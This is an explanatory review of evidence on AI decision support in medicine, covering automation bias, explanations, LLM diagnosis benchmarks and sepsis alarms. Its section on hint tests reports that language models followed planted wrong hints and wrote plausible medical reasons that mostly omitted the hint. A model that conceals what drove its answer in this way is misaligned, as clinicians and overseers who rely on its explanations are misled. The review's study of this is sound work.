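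A model that is right for 80% of patients overall may be right for only half of those affected by a shortcut or a new record system. The same explanation would harm those patients. A better explanation would help clinicians tell right advice from wrong. If it raised acceptance of right advice to 80% and cut acceptance of wrong advice to 20%, clinicians using the first model would make 83.2 correct decisions, more than they or the model would make alone.

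### How strong automation bias can be

The clearest estimate of automation bias in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

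A real product would probably be wrong less often, and the radiologists knew they were in a study. But starting with ten correct suggestions resembles what happens when a hospital installs a good model. Clinicians see it get things right for weeks, so they have little reason to check its advice when it makes its first serious error.

Many experiments can't show whether explanations reduce this bias, because they include little or no wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, a limitation noted in the paper. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and students diagnosed ear infections from images, and their accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with AI support. Only 3 of the 21 images came with a wrong diagnosis, so the average mostly reflects correct advice.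 Accuracy differed more between the images with correct advice and those with wrong advice once participants saw the advice.

### Diagnosis with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations stop a faulty model from misleading clinicians. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

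Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, as a baseline, and six with it. A standard model made the predictions for three of those six, and a deliberately biased model made the rest. The team randomly chose which clinicians would also see explanations (226 did and 231 did not).

The trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biases, and each clinician encountered one of them. The biased models always gave a high likelihood of heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, or of COPD when the researchers had applied a filter to the X-ray. Predictions for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model.

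The explanation was a colored overlay on the X-ray that marked the areas the model had used most. In an example shown by Michigan Engineering, the overlay covers a clinically relevant part of a pneumonia patient's lung. For the model biased towards heart failure, the overlay highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

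| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Explanations might therefore have recovered more than half of the loss caused by the biased model, or made it slightly worse. Even at the favorable end of the interval, clinicians would have done better without the model.

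On average, clinicians did slightly better with explanations, whichever model they saw. Unlike in the worked example, explanations did not make wrong advice more persuasive. Taken at face value, the averages imply that a model without explanations does more harm than good once about 20% of patients get biased predictions like these. With explanations, the threshold is about 33%, but the difference between the two thresholds could be due to chance.

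Clinicians may not have rejected a diagnosis of heart failure when the overlay highlighted body fat because obesity raises the risk of heart failure, so they could find a medical reason for the highlight. Jabbour told Michigan Medicine that researchers still need better tools for explaining a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand.

The study tested only this kind of explanation, so its result may not apply to a SHAP chart of hospital records. Clinicians could see the problem directly in a chart with a bar labeled "body mass index 34" at the top, whereas they had to infer it from the overlay. The study was also a survey, so the clinicians couldn't examine the patient or order another test, and they saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to notice a pattern. The biases were crude, since they applied to every patient above a cut-off. A subtler bias would probably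 affect fewer predictions but be harder to spot.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Intensive-care doctors rejected most of the dangerous advice in the simulation in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, but there is little sign that explanations were the reason. The 38 doctors prescribed fluid and vasopressor for six simulated patients with sepsis, before and after seeing the AI's recommendations. They also said whether they would stop the AI if it were about to give its recommended doses automatically.

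The researchers invented the recommendations and showed each doctor four safe ones and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones involved extreme doses, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. Each recommendation came with four explanations, which showed how much better the AI rated its choice than the alternatives, how the doses would change the predicted risk of death, which five inputs mattered most, and which three past patients had most influenced the advice.

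Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. About 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would therefore have gone ahead if nobody else had intervened. The 92% given in the paper's abstract for unsafe recommendations also counts doctors who asked for a second opinion.

Advice could also influence doctors who did not fully accept it. On average, they changed their vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from what doctors had planned, so moving even a small part of the way towards them could be a large change for the patient.

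*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyzed where 19 of these doctors looked. The eye-tracking glasses didn't work well enough for the other 19. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations (pauses of the eye) when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The average explanation drew 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that was not statistically significant.

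Nagendran and colleagues conclude that explanations did not help doctors faced with unsafe advice, but they acknowledge that their sample was probably too small to detect a difference in attention to explanations. When the advice was unsafe, attention to each explanation rose by about 25% and attention to the screen as a whole rose by 37%, so I wouldn't treat the study as good evidence that doctors ignored the explanations. The doctors also didn't look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice, which suggests that they recognized the danger from the dose itself, without investigating further.

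The study's design made it hard for explanations to help, because a given patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, and so couldn't reveal an error specific to the unsafe recommendation. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from it whether they changed any decisions. Because the doses were so extreme, the 83% may overestimate how often doctors would stop advice that was harmful but less obviously wrong.

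### When an explanation makes wrong advice more persuasive

Other experiments have found larger effects, in both directions. Jackson and colleagues' review found mixed results for explanations overall. In three studies it identified, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept incorrect advice. In two others, explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI or their sense of understanding it.

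Explanations made wrong advice more persuasive in three studies, but two of these still found that explanations improved performance overall. One of those two also found that clinicians accepted more of the correct advice. The left-hand column of the worked example shows this pattern, where gains from right advice outweigh losses from wrong advice. A hospital that looked only at average performance could conclude that the explanations were safe, although they would do harm if the model became less accurate.

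The two sets of studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Clinicians can trust advice less and still follow it, so lower trust doesn't show that they rejected more errors. To compare the findings properly, researchers would need to measure trust and acceptance in the same clinicians, separately for right and wrong advice.

The content of the explanation probably matters too, because an explanation can expose an error only if the clinician notices something wrong in it. If a model recommends more fluid because it used the wrong weight for a patient, an explanation that shows the weight lets the doctor catch the mistake. But the explanation may look sensible and make the advice more convincing if the weight is right and the model has learned a bad rule.

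Some people may not evaluate the content of an explanation at all. Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. The participants may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was sound. In Jacobs and colleagues' study of antidepressant choices, explanations did not stop clinicians from following intentionally poor recommendations.

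Clinicians also need a practical way to check an AI's advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, users are more likely to defer to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. This favors explanations that point to something a clinician can check, such as a shadow on an X-ray or a laboratory result. The title of *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, reports such an effect. But checking the evidence only helps if the clinician can then recognize wrong advice.

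### Deciding before seeing the advice

A hospital could ask clinicians to record their own decision before the AI's advice appears, so that they think about the case first. But clinicians who have committed to an answer may defend it against good advice.

Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice doesn't remove automation bias. The doctors in the simulated ward stated their doses before seeing the AI's, and still failed to reject some unsafe recommendations. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants also made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's decision and a heat map. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by about as much when the AI was right (13.0 points) but fell by twice as much when it was wrong (9.6 points).

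These losses are much smaller than those in the mammogram experiment, perhaps partly because participants had already decided on an answer. The tasks and participants also differed, so the comparison can't show whether deciding first made a difference. Only one of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed compared giving advice before clinicians made their own decision with giving it afterwards.

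### Withholding doubtful predictions

Another option, called selective prediction, is for the software to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong and tell clinicians to decide for themselves. Researchers have mostly evaluated it with simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no prediction decides as she would have without AI.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, again using cases of acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI showed all its predictions to 125 of the clinicians. For the other 134, it withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Clinicians chose whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure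 and steroids for COPD.

The table shows results for the conditions where the AI's predictions were wrong or withheld. Unneeded treatment is the share of patients without a condition who were treated for it, and missed treatment is the share of patients with a condition who weren't.

| Measure | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
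| Unneeded treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment almost back to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment. Among 100 patients with a condition, 42 would go without treatment instead of 31. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in respiratory failure, missing a treatment may be more harmful than giving an unneeded one, so the system could be worse for patients than the small loss in overall accuracy suggests.

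One possible reason is that clinicians took the missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Or the predictions still on screen may have drawn attention to the other diagnoses. Everyone also treated the three patients without AI first, so tiredness or haste later in the survey might have led clinicians in both groups to miss more treatments.

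Among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool, the rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher when the AI withheld predictions than when they worked without AI. Among those who had used one, it was 2 points higher. Experience may help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly.

The system in this experiment had access to the correct diagnoses, so it could withhold every wrong prediction. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong and would miss some of them.

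### Uncertainty, warnings and training

Developers can instead show a measure of the model's certainty with every prediction. Jackson and colleagues found only two studies of this. In one, showing certainty improved clinicians' diagnoses overall, but their performance fell when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because of automation bias. A randomized study registered at the University of California, San Francisco is designed to test whether displaying uncertainty, continuously updated probabilities or both can improve diagnosis and trust.

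Showing a model's certainty helps clinicians reject wrong advice only if the model is less certain when it is wrong. The biased models in the 2023 experiment rated the wrong diagnosis as highly likely, so displaying their certainty would have made the errors look more credible. Dataset shift causes a similar problem when it makes predicted risks too extreme.

A warning about a known failure could be more useful in such cases. From a note such as "this model overestimates heart failure in patients with obesity", a clinician would know which predictions to doubt and why. But in the experiment with dog photographs, a warning about shortcuts led people to reject the faulty model only when they also saw a concept-based explanation. Warnings are also limited to failures that someone has already found.

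In one study reviewed by Jackson and colleagues, telling clinicians how well the AI performed increased their trust in it. That is reasonable if the figures apply to the patient in front of them. But unlike a warning, an average could lead clinicians to trust the model even for the kind of patient for whom it fails.

The evidence that training helps clinicians reject wrong advice is weak. Jackson and colleagues report one study in which teaching clinicians about AI did not change their trust, a second in which knowledge of AI had no effect on decision-making performance, and a third in which it had a harmful effect. In the simulated ward, previous experience with AI made no detectable difference to whether doctors stopped unsafe advice. But these studies mostly concern general knowledge. Practice on cases where a particular model fails, with feedback after each one, might work better because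 clinicians would learn which errors to expect.

The wording of the advice may also matter. One study in the review found that clinicians agreed with an AI more often when its advice was worded as an instruction than when it only described its findings. Descriptive wording might therefore reduce automation bias, but it could also lead clinicians to ignore correct advice more often.

In the simulated ward, doctors wanted a colleague's opinion in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), so a hospital that gives them such a tool needs a senior doctor available. Colleagues can also make a doctor's decision worse. Two junior doctors who had decided to stop the AI's unsafe recommendation changed their minds when the nurse, played by a researcher, argued for it.

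## Are explanations written by language models more reliable?

A large language model can give arguments for its advice, as the nurse did in the simulated ward. Given the record of the woman with pneumonia, it might write that she probably has a clot in the lung, because her heart is beating fast and her oxygen level fell suddenly. The survey by Hou and Wang showed that many clinicians like reasons in this form. Sentences are also easier to read than a bar chart.

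But a written reason is a different kind of thing from a SHAP value, which a program calculates from the model's behavior. A language model generates its reason the same way it generates the diagnosis, one word (or part of a word) at a time. The probability of an answer made of the words w₁ to wₙ is

P(w₁ | x) × P(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁),

where x is the patient's record and the question. Nothing in this calculation measures which parts of the record produced the diagnosis. Medical texts often mention a fast heart and low oxygen together with a clot in the lung, so a model trained on them can write that reason whether or not those findings affected its answer.

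If a model writes its diagnosis first, the explanation that follows can't have influenced the diagnosis. Developers therefore often ask for the reasoning first, which is called chain of thought. The diagnosis then depends partly on the written reasoning, but that reasoning can still leave out something important, such as a diagnosis a doctor had already entered in the notes.

### Testing written reasons with hints

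Researchers usually can't see inside a commercial language model, so they test its explanations by changing the input. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Researchers can also change a detail about the patient, such as her age, and check whether the explanation mentions that detail when the diagnosis changes.

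The choice of hint affects the result. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds, including an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor and an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access to the answer key. The paper warns that the explicit wording of its hints may make models follow and mention them more often than in earlier work.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran a medical version of the test on three commercial models from 2025. They used 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without a hint, the models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. The hint stated that a particular option was correct. The table shows the results when that option was wrong.

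| Model | Followed the wrong hint | Fall in accuracy (points) | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 74 | Almost never |

When ChatGPT or Gemini followed a hint to the wrong answer, the explanation usually gave a medical argument for that answer and didn't mention the hint, so a doctor reading it would not have known where the answer came from. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but followed it about as often as the others did. In a hospital, an old or mistaken diagnosis copied from one note to the next could act as such a hint.

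The models' failure to mention the hint in their explanations is more worrying than how often they followed it, because users expect software to take account of what they tell it, and this hint was as explicit as possible. A subtler cue, making option B the correct answer to every example question, had almost no effect.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can be incomplete without being unfaithful. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. When they allowed the models more computation, the share of explanations that mentioned the hint rose as high as 90% in some settings. They also found that an unmentioned hint can change the answer by changing the written reasoning. The objection is fair about what the test measures, but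 it doesn't help the doctor much, because she won't know to check the copied diagnosis if the explanation leaves it out.

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the answers depended on the stated reasons. They asked for up to five steps of reasoning, each quoting part of the question, then blanked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Exam questions usually contain several clues to the same answer, so the remaining clues may be enough even if the removed passage was used originally. The result is therefore weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it seems. Comprehensiveness scores have the same problem when inputs contain overlapping information.

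The team reports that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and considers this a likely sign of unfaithfulness. But ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only eight questions, the ones it got wrong out of 100. Overall, the removals lowered the three models' accuracy by 1 to 5 points.

Doctors' opinions can't replace tests of faithfulness. Five doctors rated the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online and flagged invented facts in almost none of the answers, but their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

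### Diagnosing MIMIC patients

Early language models did badly on real hospital records. Hager, Jungmann and colleagues built a test called MIMIC-CDM from the records of 2,400 MIMIC-IV patients with abdominal pain (*Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, 2024). Each patient had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The model starts with the patient's history and must request examinations, laboratory tests and scans until it is ready to diagnose. In an easier version, it receives all the information at once.

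At the time, MIMIC's data-use rules barred researchers from sending records to outside services such as OpenAI's, so the team tested Llama 2 and models derived from it. On 80 patients with full information, these models scored 16 to 25 percentage points below four hospital doctors. The German residents among them averaged 87.5%, and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models were also sensitive to wording. Asking one model for the "primary diagnosis" instead of the "final diagnosis" lowered its accuracy on cholecystitis by 5.2 percentage points.

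Hager and colleagues gave language models laboratory results with their normal ranges and asked whether each result was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat correctly classified only 26.5% of the low results and 50.1% of the high ones. A model that makes such errors could call a high lactate normal in its explanation, which would then misstate the patient's condition as well as the model's reasoning.

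Newer models do much better. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Hager, presents a larger test of the same kind, with 10,000 cases and 19 diagnoses. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models in each test.

| Test | Models | All information given | Model requests information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CDM, 4 diagnoses | Based on Llama 2 | 58.8% to 67.8% | 45.5% to 54.9% |
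| MIMIC-Note-Extract, 19 diagnoses | From 2026 | 82.0% to 90.4% | 51.3% to 87.9% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the patients differ, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. The lower end of the last range shows that some recent models still do badly when they must choose which tests to request. A model that scores well with a complete record may therefore be a poor guide early in a patient's stay, when a doctor most needs a diagnosis.

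Other high scores come from easier versions of the task. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports 95.6% accuracy for GPT-4o and 96.6% for DeepSeek on MIMIC-CDM, but its prompt named the four possible diseases, while Hager's models had no such list. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this difference makes scores hard to compare. It defends using a short list because doctors also choose between a few likely diseases, although someone must first identify those diseases.

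Accuracy falls when the range of possible diagnoses is wider. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), a method using GPT-5 mini averaged 62.1% across MIMIC and two other collections of cases. On one of those collections, ER-Reason, the same method scored 21.3% with DeepSeek and 22.5% with a smaller medical model. ER-Reason is difficult partly because it is unclear how specific the diagnosis should be, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable.

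Comparisons with doctors need similar care. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) reports that its system, Decision2Care, diagnosed 87.0% of 546 admissions correctly in its best run, using the strict scoring rule from MIMIC-CDM. It compares this result with published results for four physicians, but nobody has published which admissions those physicians read. The physicians also took the history from a simulated patient whose instructions limited what it could reveal about the emergency department visit.

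Predicting a later event seems harder than diagnosing a disease. *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models for Medical Coding* tested models, including OpenAI's o3, on billing codes and readmission risk in MIMIC-IV, and none met the study's clinical performance thresholds.

### Answers in the notes and in the training data

The text of a case can reveal its diagnosis. MIMIC-CDM and MIMIC-Note-Extract take the patient's history from the discharge summary, which a doctor usually completes after the diagnosis is known. The doctor may include the symptoms that turned out to matter and omit the rest. This is a mild form of label leakage, and deleting the name of the disease doesn't remove it. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, which tested GPT-4 on 15 MIMIC-III cases, warns that its summaries may have made the diagnosis obvious even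 after the researchers removed it.

Language models may also have seen the test cases during training, which researchers call contamination. If a model can diagnose 70% of new patients correctly but has memorized the answers to a fifth of the test cases, it will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 76% on the test, 6 points above its accuracy on new patients.

Contamination is probably less common with MIMIC than with public exam questions, because users have to agree not to share the records. Schwethelm and colleagues sent discharge summaries to Google's Gemini models, but through a service that retains no data. Outsiders still can't rule out contamination, because thousands of papers use MIMIC, some may print extracts from patients' notes, and developers of commercial models rarely publish a full list of their training data.

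One check for memorization is to give the model the beginning of a case and see whether it continues the text word for word. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, did this with GPT-4 and published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The continuations bore little resemblance to the originals, so GPT-4 had probably not memorized the wording. It might still have learned a diagnosis from another page that discussed the same case, which is why unpublished cases are a better safeguard.

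### Physicians with a language model

The best-known trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with GPT-4 and their usual resources or with the usual resources alone. They had an hour for up to six unpublished cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know each physician's group scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

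The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial found no clear benefit but doesn't exclude a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, and its estimated advantage over the physicians without it was 16 points (2 to 30).

This result doesn't mean GPT-4 would be a better doctor. Clinicians had already selected and summarized the relevant facts, and GPT-4 answered only six cases, three times each. The researchers had also refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, while 14 of the 50 physicians had used a language model at most once. The scoring may have favored GPT-4 too, since it gave points for writing out evidence on both sides, which a language model does quickly but a busy physician may skip.

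*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites later work in which physicians improved modestly with GPT-4, and suggests that they may benefit more when they learn how to use it or when it is part of a collaborative workflow. But learning how to use a model does not necessarily teach physicians to recognize when it is wrong.

### Errors planted in the answers

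Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, registered a trial to test this directly. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unchanged. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the other group's recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

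*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average reasoning score of 84.9% with unchanged recommendations and 73.3% with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged recommendations and 76.1% with planted errors.

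These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether physicians given the flawed recommendations did worse than they would have on their own. Their 20 hours of training did not prevent the errors from lowering their scores.

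The same team tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). All 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than those who did not.

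This is encouraging, but the researchers had written the errors themselves. Another language model can probably spot an error that someone has inserted into a good answer. But when a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because a case is misleading, other models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and approve the answer.

There is little evidence from real consultations. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial, a classifier could hardly distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who didn't. The paper calls this compelling evidence that physicians were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. But the notes could also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what physicians would have written anyway, and the trial provides little evidence of how they would respond to a wrong suggestion.

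### Do the written reasons make a difference?

The planted-error trials tested whole recommendations, so they can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the reasons given for it. Fluent, confident language could plausibly make automation bias worse, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that tested this directly.

Spitzer and colleagues come closer to answering this question. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The table compares them. For the list of five diagnoses, GPT-4's accuracy and the last column refer to the first diagnosis on the list.

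| Output shown | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (points) | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 | 63% to 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five, but radiologists followed wrong answers about as often with the reasoning as with the bare diagnosis.

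Some of the benefit came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasoning. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference in accuracy, but it was no longer significant in an analysis of only the cases where all three outputs were right or all three were wrong.

Radiologists also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasoning was sound. When GPT-4 gave a correct diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, they accepted the diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time when it was incorrect.

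## What should be shown before a model is used on patients?

Hospitals already use prediction models on patients, sometimes with little independent evidence that they work. Among the best documented are two sepsis alarms, one from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, and one from researchers at Johns Hopkins University, called TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System). Studies of Epic's alarm have mostly measured how well it predicts sepsis, while the main TREWS studies examined what happened to patients after an alert.

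### The Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018. The first version was a form of logistic regression that gave each patient a new score every 15 minutes. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine. They described this as the first independent validation, although hundreds of hospitals already had the model.

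Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). The AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the hospital's threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). Only 843 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one case. (*Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrects the paper's original figure of 15 to 8.) The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). It also added little to what clinicians already knew, since it flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

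According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied that the analysis ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Epic also said that the threshold was low, which suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher threshold would also miss more than the 67% of cases already missed, and it wouldn't change the AUROC. The point about tuning is a better defense, but it also means that a hospital can't rely on the developer's figures until it has tuned the model and tested the result.

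Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from how sepsis was labeled. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted every case hospitals billed as sepsis and set its onset at the moment a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores produced after the clinician had acted. Singh doesn't call Epic's analysis wrong, but a model can't help doctors recognize sepsis sooner if it only predicts when they will recognize it.

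*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an article from October 2026, reports figures for the Epic model that fit this account: 87% with all the data, 63% with only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The article describes these as shares of high-risk patients identified, but they are probably AUROCs, in which case the last one is barely better than chance. It also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

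Epic's model was a logistic regression, which is about as readable as prediction models get, and Epic told Fierce Healthcare that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs. A lack of explanation was therefore not the main problem. The inputs included antibiotics, so anyone who looked could have noticed that the score depended partly on a doctor's existing suspicion of infection. But they couldn't have learned from the formula that the AUROC in Michigan would be 0.63.

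### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organizations still had the original.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version at four health systems that had switched it on. Two other studies evaluated it in the Boston area while clinicians couldn't see its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) did so at Mass General Brigham, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) did so at Tufts Medicine. The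 table gives their results for sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3.

| Evaluation | Hospital visits | Retrained locally? | AUROC per visit | AUROC per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.75 to 0.85 (next 12 hours) |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) |

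The revision is a real improvement. On the same patients at the four systems, the original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 per visit.

The last two columns differ in how the model's scores were evaluated. For the per-visit figure, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients who never developed it. Clinicians can't choose scores this way because they don't know when sepsis will begin. For the per-prediction figure, the team checked at each hour of the stay whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. There were 6 false alerts for every correct one when counted per visit, and 24 when counted per prediction. When the team simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, as hospitals do to spare their staff, the AUROC fell to 0.53. The team suspects that early false alerts suppressed later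 correct ones.

Local retraining may explain part of the gap between the AUROC of 0.62 at Tufts and 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, and differences in how AUROC was calculated may explain some of the rest. Tuttle and colleagues averaged a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay. Dutta and colleagues probably pooled all the hours, which also raises the AUROC of a model that gives higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins.

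The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients and the definition of sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and most of those people are easy to tell apart from someone with sepsis. The AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department were counted. For predictions about the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Changing the definition of sepsis moved the per-visit AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94, although the model's scores were the same.

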